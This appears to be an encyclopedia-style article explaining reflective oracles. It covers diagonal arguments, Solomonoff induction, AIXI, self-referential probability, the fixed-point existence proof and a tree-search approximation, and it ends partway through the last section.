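# Reflective oracles and how idealized agents can predict one another

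## Why two perfect predictors cannot both be ordinary programs

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device in computability theory and game theory that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program can itself consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it to describe idealized agents that reason perfectly about a world containing other agents of the same kind. Later work applied it to an older question in game theory, which is whether players who learn by updating their beliefs can give nonzero probability to the strategies the other players actually use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed treatment. The oracle is meant to get around the fact that two perfect predictors cannot both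 be ordinary programs, which a very small game is enough to show.

### Matching Pennies between programs

In Matching Pennies, two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, simultaneously choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if their choices agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ.

Fallenstein and colleagues consider two programs playing against each other. Each program is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a fixed list of instructions with unlimited memory and time. Both are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same output. Before choosing, each receives a complete description of the world, including its opponent's source code. Suppose that each predicts the other correctly and plays the winning reply.

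The two players cannot both predict each other correctly. Each player has a winning reply to heads and a winning reply to tails, so a player who predicts correctly never loses, but one of them must lose every round. Suppose the matcher plays heads. If the mismatcher predicts this, it plays tails. If the matcher predicts that reply, it also plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads.

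The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. If the matcher and the mismatcher both do this, neither ever chooses a coin, because the matcher starts by running the mismatcher's code, which starts by running the matcher's code, and so on without end. Wyeth and colleagues point to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned from what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

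This regress comes from using simulation to predict, and it occurs even when consistent predictions exist. If the rules were changed so that both players won when the coins matched, both could choose heads and correctly predict each other, but two programs that began by simulating each other would still run forever. In Matching Pennies, no other method works either, including inspecting source code without running it. A separate argument shows this without relying on simulation.

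### The diagonal argument

Suppose P is a predictor that, given the text of any program that halts and outputs 0 or 1, halts and gives the right output. We can then write a program D that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and outputs the opposite of P's answer. If P halts on D, then D halts too, and P is wrong about it. If P runs forever on D, so does D, and P avoids the mistake only by making no prediction. The argument applies however P works. Logicians call it a diagonal argument, and much the same construction shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it ever halts.

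D has no opponent, but the same contradiction arises when two programs play Matching Pennies. The matcher plays the side it predicts the mismatcher will play, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of the side it predicts the matcher will play. If both predictions are right, the two coins must both match and differ, which is impossible.

D can follow the instruction "obtain the text of D" by building its own text from a shorter description. It doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would be impossible because the text would have to be longer than itself. An English version of this trick is the instruction: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it writes the instruction itself.

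Kleene's second recursion theorem makes this general. Take any program Q that expects two inputs, a program text and some data x. The theorem supplies a program e that does on x exactly what Q does on the pair (e, x). The construction is short:

- For any text t, let s(t) be the text of the program "on input x, run t on the pair (t, x)". Getting from t to s(t) is only copying.
- Let t₀ be the program that, on a pair (t, x), works out s(t) and runs Q on (s(t), x).
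- Put e = s(t₀). On input x, e runs t₀ on (t₀, x), and t₀ then runs Q on (s(t₀), x), which is (e, x).

If Q is "run P on the text and output the opposite", then the program e is D. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the same technique yields two programs that have access to each other's source code, so the set-up of the game is legitimate.

Economists have reached related results. *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, and that this remains true when attention is restricted to machines that optimize. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that when both algorithms are common knowledge, rational play is possible against rational opponents on a natural subset of solvable games. It is also possible on many other domains, but each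 domain needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. Canning's positive result therefore does not restore the universal predictor that a perfectly rational player was supposed to have.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

Perhaps the players are too weak to predict each other, and stronger machines could. An oracle machine is a program that can also ask questions of an outside source, called an oracle, and get each answer in a single step. The oracle doesn't have to be something anyone could build, because its purpose is to let us study what would follow if some problem were solved. The best-known kind is the halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any ordinary program ever halts.

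A player with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program. To learn whether program M plays heads, the player writes a second program that runs M, halts if M plays heads, and otherwise loops forever. It then asks the oracle whether this second program halts. It can check for tails in the same way. An ordinary program can therefore never beat such a player at Matching Pennies.

If both players have the halting oracle, the advantage disappears. What each player does now depends on the oracle's replies, and a halting oracle covers only programs that work without one. A stronger oracle could cover machines that use the halting oracle, but not machines that use the stronger oracle itself. If it did, the same contradiction would arise from a version of D that queries the oracle instead of P. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the resulting arithmetical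 hierarchy, in which a machine computes each level by consulting a halting oracle for the level below. A player higher in the hierarchy can predict players at lower levels, but not players at its own level.

Finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory, have a similar gap. In a repeated game, every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best response that an automaton can also carry out, but finding that response may require a Turing machine. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that the gap remains even if Turing machines are the standard for both carrying out strategies and finding best responses.

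Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, imagined that play begins with the players exchanging Gödel numbers, whole numbers that encode the complete text of each machine. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other program, can do this as a spectator by running both players and waiting for them to choose. But in the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

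### Mixed strategies, and what they leave unexplained

That conclusion assumes that predicting a player means naming the side of the coin they will choose. Classical game theory also allows mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, so one can predict those probabilities instead of the action itself.

If the mismatcher plays heads with probability q, the matcher wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. If q is above ½, the matcher does best to play heads every time, but then the mismatcher should never play heads, which contradicts q being above ½. A q below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. So q must be ½, and the same reasoning gives ½ for the matcher. These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Each player can have a perfectly accurate forecast of the other,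 "heads with probability one half", without being able to exploit it. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in the same way, because they can randomize some of their answers.

Fallenstein and colleagues think that classical game theory leaves part of the problem unexplained. Stating a game requires a list of its players, and the theory treats whatever is on that list differently from everything else. A reasoner can use the laws of physics to calculate where a falling rock will land, but the theory has an opponent do whatever equilibrium prescribes. Yet opponents are physical objects too, no more fundamental than rocks, and a complete physical description of the world would not single them out. If players are computable processes inside a computable world, something should explain how a process that works out the consequences of its actions ends up playing heads half the time, and the classical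 theory doesn't explain this because it starts from mixed strategies.

Wyeth and colleagues raise a second objection, that it is unclear why players who form beliefs and act on them should learn to play any particular equilibrium. Against a mismatcher with q = ½, the matcher wins half the time whether it always plays heads, always plays tails, or mixes the two. Its beliefs therefore give it no reason to flip a fair coin, although the equilibrium requires it to.

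### Prediction with a prior over programs

A player that has not seen its opponent's code has to learn from experience, and the standard account of learning is Bayesian. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses and assigns each a weight; these weights are called the prior. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The learner's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate over time if the true hypothesis is on the list with a positive weight, but in general not otherwise.

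In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict that considers every program. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by giving each program a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. The prior probability M(x) of seeing a sequence that starts with x is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x, and the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x). Shorter programs get more weight. A program that prints 0101… forever needs only a few instructions, while one that prints the same pattern but breaks off after a thousand bits must also store the number 1,000, which takes around ten more bits and so divides its weight by about a thousand.

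Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Solomonoff induction converges to the correct belief about any hypothesis when the data come from any computable probability distribution. Leike adds that when the sequence is deterministic, the length of the shortest program that produces it bounds the number of wrong predictions.

Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are programs that take in the actions so far and return the next percept, again with more weight on simpler programs. AIXI averages over all these hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Any opponent is part of the environment, so AIXI doesn't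 need a list of players. But AIXI itself is outside the environment, connected to it only by an input and an output channel.

None of the environments on AIXI's list can contain anything as powerful as AIXI. A proof that Leike gives for Solomonoff's prior, M, shows why. Suppose M were computable. Then a program could, like the environment D, consult the predictor and do the opposite, outputting at each step whichever bit M makes less probable. Each step at least halves the probability M gives the sequence so far, so after t bits that probability is at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the program is itself on the list, with some fixed weight w, so M must always give its output a probability of at least w. This is a contradiction, because 2⁻ᵗ is smaller than w for large t. So M is not computable.

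Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, reach the same limit by starting with a learner, Solomonoff induction. It must return a prediction even when some of its hypotheses loop forever, so it needs a halting oracle, but a halting oracle works only for machines that have no access to one. They consider a weaker device that reports a hypothesis's next bit if there is one and may report either bit if the hypothesis loops. This device also fails, because a program can query it about the program's own output and then return the opposite bit. Such a program always halts, so the device is required to predict its output correctly, but any bit the device reports will be wrong.

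When two copies of AIXI play Matching Pennies, each copy's hypotheses include every computable opponent but not the other copy, which is incomputable. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to either of them, though variants of AIXI built on reflective oracles can model agents as powerful as themselves.

### Grades of computability

Some uncomputable functions are further from being computable than others, and the difference matters a good deal for the results about reflective oracles. Leike argues that an ideal of a perfect agent is useless if ordinary programs cannot even approximate it. The grades below follow the definitions of Wyeth and colleagues.

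| Grade | What a program can do for f(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Output the exact value and halt | The nth prime number |
| Estimable | Given k, output a number within 1/k of the value and halt | The probability that a coin-flipping program which always halts outputs 1 |
| Lower semicomputable | Output better and better lower bounds that converge to the value | Solomonoff's prior M(x) |
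| Limit-computable | Output guesses that converge to the value | Solomonoff's prediction M(xb)/M(x) |

*On Empirical Entropy* (2011) uses the textbook example, the nth prime. For the coin-flipping program, we can try longer and longer runs of coin flips and add up the probability of those that lead to output 1, which gives a rising lower bound. Doing the same for the other outputs and subtracting their total from one gives a falling upper bound. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the general method, which is to compute bounds from both sides and stop when they are close enough.

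The recipe fails if the program may never halt. Some of the probability then belongs to no output, so the upper bound stays too high and only the lower bound is useful. M(x) has this problem. We can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far, but we never know how much weight is still to come.

The estimates of M(xb) and M(x) both rise as the program runs, so the estimate of the prediction M(xb)/M(x) can move either way and is not a lower bound. Leike proves that no other method produces rising lower bounds for the prediction either. That leaves what he calls an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and take its current guess, which will be close to the true value if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to tell whether it has.

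Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not even limit-computable, because two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and approximating their values may never reveal the tie. A limit-computable version exists if AIXI may instead take any action whose value is within some fixed ε of the best. This version is still not an ordinary program, at least for the universal machine that Leike uses in the proof, so AIXI's hypotheses would not include an opponent of this kind either.

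## What a reflective oracle answers, and how it avoids the liar paradox

The predictors considered so far failed because they had to state a program's output, and a program given the answer could output the opposite. A reflective oracle instead answers questions about probabilities, and it may choose some of its answers at random. A program can still do the opposite of the oracle's answer, but if that answer is random, the program's output is random too, and the oracle can be right about the probability of each output.

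### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues work with probabilistic oracle machines, which can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the text of a machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle O. Then O is reflective if, for every query (M, p):

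- when P(M = 1) > p, O answers 1 with certainty;
- when P(M = 1) < p, O answers 0 with certainty.

For now, a pair (M, p) counts as a query only if M, running with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer 1, answer 0 or randomize with any probability. So an answer of 1 shows only that P(M = 1) is at least p, and an answer of 0 shows only that it is at most p. This freedom hardly matters when M ignores the oracle. If such a machine outputs 1 with probability ⅓, O must answer 1 for every p below ⅓ and 0 for every p above it, and can choose freely only at p = ⅓.

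Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they repeat the same query. We can therefore describe the oracle completely by listing, for each query, the probability that it answers 1.

The definition is circular. M may consult O, so P(M = 1) can depend on the list, and the list has to agree with P(M = 1). The two conditions are something like an equation with the unknown on both sides. We can use them to check whether a proposed list is consistent, but they don't give a method for computing the answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one list satisfies both conditions for all queries at once.

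### The liar and the truth-teller

Let M be the machine that queries the oracle on (M, p) and outputs the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, p). M can obtain its own code by Kleene's theorem, as the program D did. Fallenstein and colleagues use p = ½, but any p works.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x.

- If 1 − x > p, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1. But then 1 − x is 0, which is not greater than p.
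- If 1 − x < p, the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0. But then 1 − x is 1, which is not less than p.
- If 1 − x = p, the oracle is free to randomize, and x = 1 − p is consistent.

So the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 1 − p. When p is 0.3, it answers 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, exactly the threshold in the query. An oracle that never randomized would always give the same answer to this query, and it would be wrong about M for every p strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that when p = ½, every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin.

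Other machines can still use the oracle to estimate how often the liar outputs 1. The queries (M, 0.29) and (M, 0.31) always return 1 and 0, respectively, so the liar's probability of outputting 1 is between 0.29 and 0.31. No machine can predict the output of a particular run, because it depends on a coin the oracle has not yet flipped.

A variant of the liar shows why independent calls matter. Suppose a machine N makes the query (N, ½) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If each answer is 1 with probability x, then N outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². The same reasoning by cases shows that (1 − x)² must equal ½, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The oracle therefore sometimes needs irrational probabilities, even though every p in a query is rational. If the oracle instead repeated its first answer, N would behave like the ordinary liar, and x would have to be ½.

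Now let M output the oracle's answer unchanged, so that M = O(M, p). Logicians call the corresponding sentence, "This sentence is true", a truth-teller. P(M = 1) is then x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is above p, the oracle must always answer 1, which gives the solution x = 1. If x is below p, it must always answer 0, which gives x = 0. If x equals p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, so x = p is also consistent. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the solutions are therefore exactly 0, p and 1.

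When p is 0.3, the truth-teller can output 1 with probability 0, 0.3 or 1, and the oracle's answers are correct in each case. It can't output 1 with probability 0.5, because 0.5 is above 0.3, so the oracle would have to answer 1 on every call and the truth-teller would always output 1. The definition therefore allows more than one reflective oracle. Two such oracles can give different answers about the truth-teller, and in a game they can lead to different equilibria.

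### Machines that may never halt

The definition above leaves out machines that run forever, either always or with some probability. Benya Fallenstein (2015) notes in *Multibit reflective oracles* that, by the diagonal argument, such machines cannot be filtered out before making any queries if the machines can consult the oracle themselves.

We also cannot apply the two conditions unchanged to every machine. Consider a machine L that repeats the query (L, ½) until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1. Again let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is less than 1, the oracle eventually answers 0, so L outputs 1 with probability 1. The oracle must then always answer 1, which contradicts x being less than 1. If x is 1, L loops forever and P(L = 1) is 0. The oracle must then always answer 0, which contradicts x being 1. So no oracle satisfies the conditions for L.

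Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by requiring the oracle to answer 0 in fewer cases. It has to answer 0 only when P(M ≠ 0) < p, or equivalently when P(M = 0) > 1 − p, where M ≠ 0 includes running forever as well as outputting 1. The requirement is unchanged for a machine that is certain to halt and output a bit. For L, the value x = 1 is now consistent, because L then never halts and so never contradicts the oracle's answer.

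Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every p above 0.8. Between those values it may give either answer, as if the remaining 0.3 could go to either output. A machine that never halts has no probability of outputting 0 or 1, so the oracle may give any answer to any query about it.

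This freedom also stops us from using the oracle to solve the halting problem in the obvious way. Given some program, we can write a machine M that runs it and outputs 1 if it halts, and then query the oracle with (M, ½). If the program halts, the answer is 1. If it doesn't, M never halts either and the answer could be 0 or 1. So an answer of 0 proves that the program runs forever, but after an answer of 1 we still don't know whether it halts. Leike and colleagues show that a cleverer method won't help, since no single machine can decide halting for every choice of reflective oracle.

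### Finding probabilities by binary search

The oracle's answers are single bits, but a machine can use them to work out a probability. Suppose that, for a given machine M, there is a number q such that the oracle always answers 1 when p is below q and always answers 0 when p is above q. If M is certain to halt and output a bit, q is P(M = 1).

A binary search finds q. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and puts a query with p at the midpoint. If the answer is 1 it keeps the upper half, and if the answer is 0 it keeps the lower half. Then it repeats the step on the half it kept. For the liar with p = 0.3, the search goes like this:

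| Value of p in the search's query | Answer | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

If a midpoint equals q, the oracle may answer at random, but the search still converges to q because q is an endpoint of both halves. As Wyeth and colleagues put it, q is estimable for a machine with access to the oracle.

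The search uses only M's text and never runs M, so two players can estimate each other's probabilities without the endless regress of simulating each other. The search also works on machines that never halt, where it converges to whatever crossover point the oracle has.

For a machine that may not halt, the crossover point determines how the probability of not halting is split between the two outputs. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, which leaves a 0.3 probability of not halting. If the oracle's crossover point for it is 0.6, then 0.1 of the missing probability goes to output 1 and 0.2 goes to output 0, giving them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The machine's own output probabilities form a semimeasure, whose total may be less than 1, and the oracle's probabilities form its completion, a probability distribution that gives each output at least as much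 probability as the machine did.

Completion also works for sequences. Suppose a machine T reads the symbols so far and outputs the next one. Multiplying its probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole sequence, but some probability is lost at every step where T may fail to halt. If the oracle completes each step, the products define a proper distribution over infinite sequences.

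A machine can also draw samples from the completion. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it runs the search for q. It outputs 1 once the digits show that the number lies below the search interval, and 0 once they show that it lies above. This machine halts with probability 1 and outputs 1 with probability q. So for every oracle machine that may run forever, there is another that almost surely halts and whose output follows the completed distribution.

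This helps define a version of Solomonoff's prior that covers machines with access to the oracle. The natural way to build one is with a machine that picks the text of another machine at random, favouring short texts, and then runs it. Some of the machines it picks stop producing output, so the resulting probabilities sum to less than 1. Benya Fallenstein notes that the oracle solves this problem, because its answers about the sampling machine already describe a complete distribution. Like Solomonoff's prior, that distribution is useful for learning because, for any particular machine, it gives every finite string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the machine gives it.

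How the oracle divides the missing probability can depend on the machine's code as well as its behavior. Wyeth and colleagues note that different machines can produce the same semimeasure but get different completions. Leike and colleagues write that a machine which runs other machines gets the same completion as they do, but their definition doesn't seem to guarantee this. If one machine never halts and a second only runs the first, the definition doesn't constrain the oracle's answers about either.

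### Looser and stricter versions

The binary search above assumed a single crossover point, but Fallenstein and colleagues' conditions do not require one. In the example with 0.3 missing, those conditions would let an oracle answer 0 at p = 0.6 and 1 at p = 0.7. The oracles constructed in their existence proof do have a crossover point, because the proof assigns each machine one number and bases the answers on it. All versions of the definition treat machines that are certain to halt and output a bit the same way, but they differ in how much they restrict the oracle's answers about other machines.

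Leike and colleagues keep the looser conditions. Their queries also include an input x, so one can ask what a machine will do after a particular history, as a repeated game requires. In the example, their definition allows an oracle to flip a new coin for every query between 0.5 and 0.8, so the binary search may end at a different point each time. They define the completed probability of output 1 as the average of these end points and give the rest to output 0, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the looser conditions slightly simplify the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

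The looser conditions do not extend easily to machines with more than two possible outputs. With three outputs, we would need a separate search for the probability of each, and the conditions do not require the results to sum to 1. For a machine that never halts, all three searches could end at 0, or all three at 1, and neither result is a probability distribution.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore build the crossover points into the definition. For each machine T and input x, every possible output symbol a has its own crossover point qₐ, and:

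- the crossover points sum to 1;
- qₐ is at least the probability that T outputs a on input x;
- the oracle answers 1 to a query about a when p < qₐ, and 0 when p > qₐ.

Oracles that meet the stricter conditions are called step reflective oracles. With these oracles, the search for each symbol always ends at the same place, so no averaging is needed, and the crossover points are the completed probabilities.

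In a game, a machine that represents a player should output an action, while one that represents the environment should output a percept, and different players may have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with one oracle and give every symbol a type. Separate oracles for each set of symbols would not work, because each would have to answer queries about machines that consult the others. With types, the crossover points sum to 1 within each type, and the oracle treats an output of the wrong type as a failure to halt and redistributes its probability. This lets them describe players and their environment without first translating every action and percept into bits.

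An earlier extension, in Benya Fallenstein's post, allowed queries about whether a machine's output begins with a given string of bits. The extension made simplicity priors easier to define but added no power, since one can get the same information from single-bit queries by asking for the probability of each bit given the bits before it.

### From truth predicates to oracles

The idea of a reflective oracle grew out of work in logic. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds for exactly its true sentences. With such a predicate, the language could express the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Logicians usually respond by defining truth in a separate, higher-level language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false.

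The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, gave another way to avoid the liar paradox. It showed that a language can contain its own probability function, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system is certain that it does, but may remain uncertain about the exact value. For example, a sentence equivalent to "My probability is below 0.3" gets a probability of exactly 0.3, and the system also gives probability 0.3 to the claim that the sentence's probability is below 0.3. The reflective oracle's random answer about the liar avoids the paradox in a similar way.

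*How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, extending Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Some sentences have only bounds on their probability, which can be as wide as 0 and 1. A sentence with those bounds is much like a machine that never halts, whose output probabilities are undetermined until the oracle completes them.

Benya Fallenstein (2014) combined Christiano's idea with the mixed strategies of game theory in the post *Topological truth predicates*. The post defines a function θ of two sentences that cannot both be true. If the sentences meet a technical condition, θ is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if both are false. Suppose the first sentence is "action a has strictly higher expected utility than action b" and the second is the reverse. An agent that takes action b with probability θ, and otherwise takes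 a, always chooses a best action. It can randomize only when the two actions are equally good, and this is enough for two such agents to play Matching Pennies without contradiction.

That version relied on set theory with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets. In a comment on the post, Christiano said that few people could follow it in that form and proposed probabilistic oracle machines instead. He had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle would return a number close to the range between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0), so it already allowed for machines that may not halt.

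Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015), lists the versions that followed in *Forum Digest*. Fallenstein's first oracle answered 0 about a machine unless it halted with every possible oracle, and defining a simplicity prior with it required extra devices to protect the queries. The January 2015 version dropped this rule and let the oracle fill in the missing probability. Fallenstein had already proved that a suitable θ exists, using the kind of fixed-point theorem that game theorists use to show that Nash equilibria exist. The proofs for the oracle versions use the same method.

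## Why reflective oracles exist, and how closely they can be computed

Checking machines one at a time cannot prove that a reflective oracle exists, even though the liar, the truth-teller and the looping machine L each have at least one consistent answer. There are infinitely many machines, many of them query the oracle about one another, and changing one answer can make others wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore handle all the machines at once. They take a complete guess at the oracle's behavior, define what counts as a correction of that guess, and prove that some guess is a correction of itself.

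### Two tables that correct each other

A guess consists of two tables. The answer table gives, for each query (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The output table gives, for each machine M, a number e(M) between 0 and 1, which stands for M's probability of outputting 1. The two tables in an arbitrary guess need not be consistent with each other.

We correct the answer table by looking at the output table. The new entry for the query (M, p) is:

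- 1 if e(M) > p;
- 0 if e(M) < p;
- any number from 0 to 1 if e(M) = p.

We correct the output table by looking one step ahead in each machine's run. We count the contents of a machine's memory as part of its description, so M after one step is another machine with its own entry in the table. The new entry for M depends on what M does in that step.

| M's first step | New entry for M |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that turns M into N | e(N) |
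| A coin flip that turns M into N with probability r, and otherwise into N′ | r·e(N) + (1 − r)·e(N′) |
| A query that turns M into N if the answer is 1 and into N′ if it is 0, where the answer table gives the answer 1 probability x | x·e(N) + (1 − x)·e(N′) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

Now suppose a guess is one of its own corrections, so that every rule holds with the same tables on both sides. Then e(M) is the average of the entries for the states M can reach in one step. It is therefore also the average over the states M can reach in two steps, or in t steps. Runs that have output 1 by then contribute 1 to the average, runs that have output 0 contribute 0, and unfinished runs contribute something in between. So e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most the probability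 that it does not output 0 within t steps. This is true for every t, which gives

P(M = 1) ≤ e(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

The answer table has a 1 for every p below e(M) and a 0 for every p above it. So e(M) is a crossover point for M, and the oracle meets the definition even for machines that may never halt.

Fixed-point theorems would not apply if the output table were filled in with each machine's true output probability, computed from the answer table, because that probability can jump. For example, the machine L, which repeats its query until the answer is 0, outputs 1 with probability 1 if the oracle has any chance of answering 0, and with probability 0 otherwise. Looking only one step ahead instead gives the equation e(L) = x·e(L) + (1 − x), where x is the probability of the answer 1. The only solution is e(L) = 1 when x is below 1, but every value, including 1, is a solution when x = 1,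 so the jump disappears. The consistent tables for L have x = 1 and e(L) anywhere from ½ to 1.

### The fixed-point theorem

In the simplest case, there is a single number x between 0 and 1, and each x has an interval of allowed corrections. If we plot all of each x's corrections above it and the graph has no gaps, it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and at that point x is one of its own corrections. Shizuo Kakutani generalized this to any finite number of dimensions, and Ky Fan extended it to infinitely many in 1952. The existence proof needs Fan's version because the two tables have infinitely many entries.

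The theorem requires the set of all guesses to be convex and compact. It is convex because any weighted average of two guesses, taken entry by entry, is also a guess. Compactness here means that every infinite sequence of guesses has a subsequence in which every entry converges. This holds because all entries lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also has three requirements for the corrections.

- Every guess must have at least one correction. Each rule concerns a single entry and allows at least one number between 0 and 1, so the rules cannot conflict.
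- The average of two corrections of the same guess must also be a correction. This holds because, for a given guess, each entry of a correction either has only one possible value or may take any value from 0 to 1.
- The corrections must survive limits. If a sequence of guesses converges to G, and corrections of those guesses converge to H, then H must be a correction of G.

The last condition takes the most work to check. The rules for the output table are equations whose two sides change continuously, so they still hold in the limit. For the answer table, if e(M) > p in G, then e(M) > p in every guess from some point in the sequence onward. The corrections of those guesses all have a 1 for the query (M, p), so H does too. The case e(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1. If e(M) = p in G, then e(M) may have been above p, below p or alternating between the two in the sequence of guesses.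 The entry in H could then be anything, but the rules allow every value at equality.

The liar shows why that freedom is needed. It outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to (M, p), so if x is the probability of the answer 1, the liar's entry in the output table is 1 − x. The correction of x is then 1 when x is below 1 − p, 0 when x is above 1 − p, and anything from 0 to 1 when x equals 1 − p. Its graph stays at height 1 until x = 1 − p, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The graph meets the diagonal only on the vertical part, at x = 1 − p, which is the answer the previous section found by cases.

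If the oracle had to be deterministic, x could only be 0 or 1. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the correction of 0 is 1 and the correction of 1 is 0, so there is no fixed point. The theorem no longer applies because the average of two different deterministic tables is not deterministic. Allowing random answers is not enough by itself. If the oracle had to answer 0 whenever the probability equals p but could otherwise randomize, the vertical part of the liar's graph would shrink to one point on the bottom line, and the graph would jump over the diagonal, leaving no fixed point.

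Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that if we fix the answers to any set of queries however we like, there is still an oracle that gives those answers and is correct on all other queries. The proof barely changes, since the corrected entry for a fixed query is the value we chose. For a finite set of queries, the next section describes a more elementary construction of an oracle from the Nash equilibria of a game.

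For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues make each entry of the output table a probability distribution over the output symbols, instead of a single number. A machine that halts with symbol a gets the distribution with all its probability on a. Every other rule copies a distribution, averages two of them or allows any distribution, so correcting an entry always gives another distribution. The crossover points of a fixed point therefore sum to 1, as the definition of a step reflective oracle requires.

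### Finding an oracle by tree search

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable tables exist but gives no method for finding them. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it at first seemed that the completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, where no finite stack of halting oracles could compute them. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which makes it far less complex than that.

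The program that approximates the oracle first numbers all the queries. A k-partial oracle gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ k-partial oracles. There are three at level 1, because the only query can have probability 0, ½ or 1, then 25 at level 2 and 729 at level 3. Both papers give the count at level 1 as two, but this doesn't affect the argument.

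A machine running with a k-partial oracle stops without output after k steps, or as soon as it makes a query that is not among the first k. For a query whose entry is v, it gets the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where a negative number counts as 0. With the remaining probability, it stops without output. The margin of 2⁻ᵏ allows for later changes to the entry.

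The program then checks the partial oracle for consistency. For each of the first k queries (M, p), it does the following:

- if the cautious run of M outputs 1 with probability above p, the entry must be exactly 1;
- if the cautious run outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the entry must be exactly 0.

This takes finite time because the runs are at most k steps long and the program can try every sequence of coin flips and answers.

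The search moves from level k to level k + 1 by choosing an entry for the new query and adjusting each old entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The partial oracles therefore form a tree with finitely many branches at every node. The program follows a branch as long as its partial oracles pass the check. When no continuation of a node passes, the program backs up and tries another branch.

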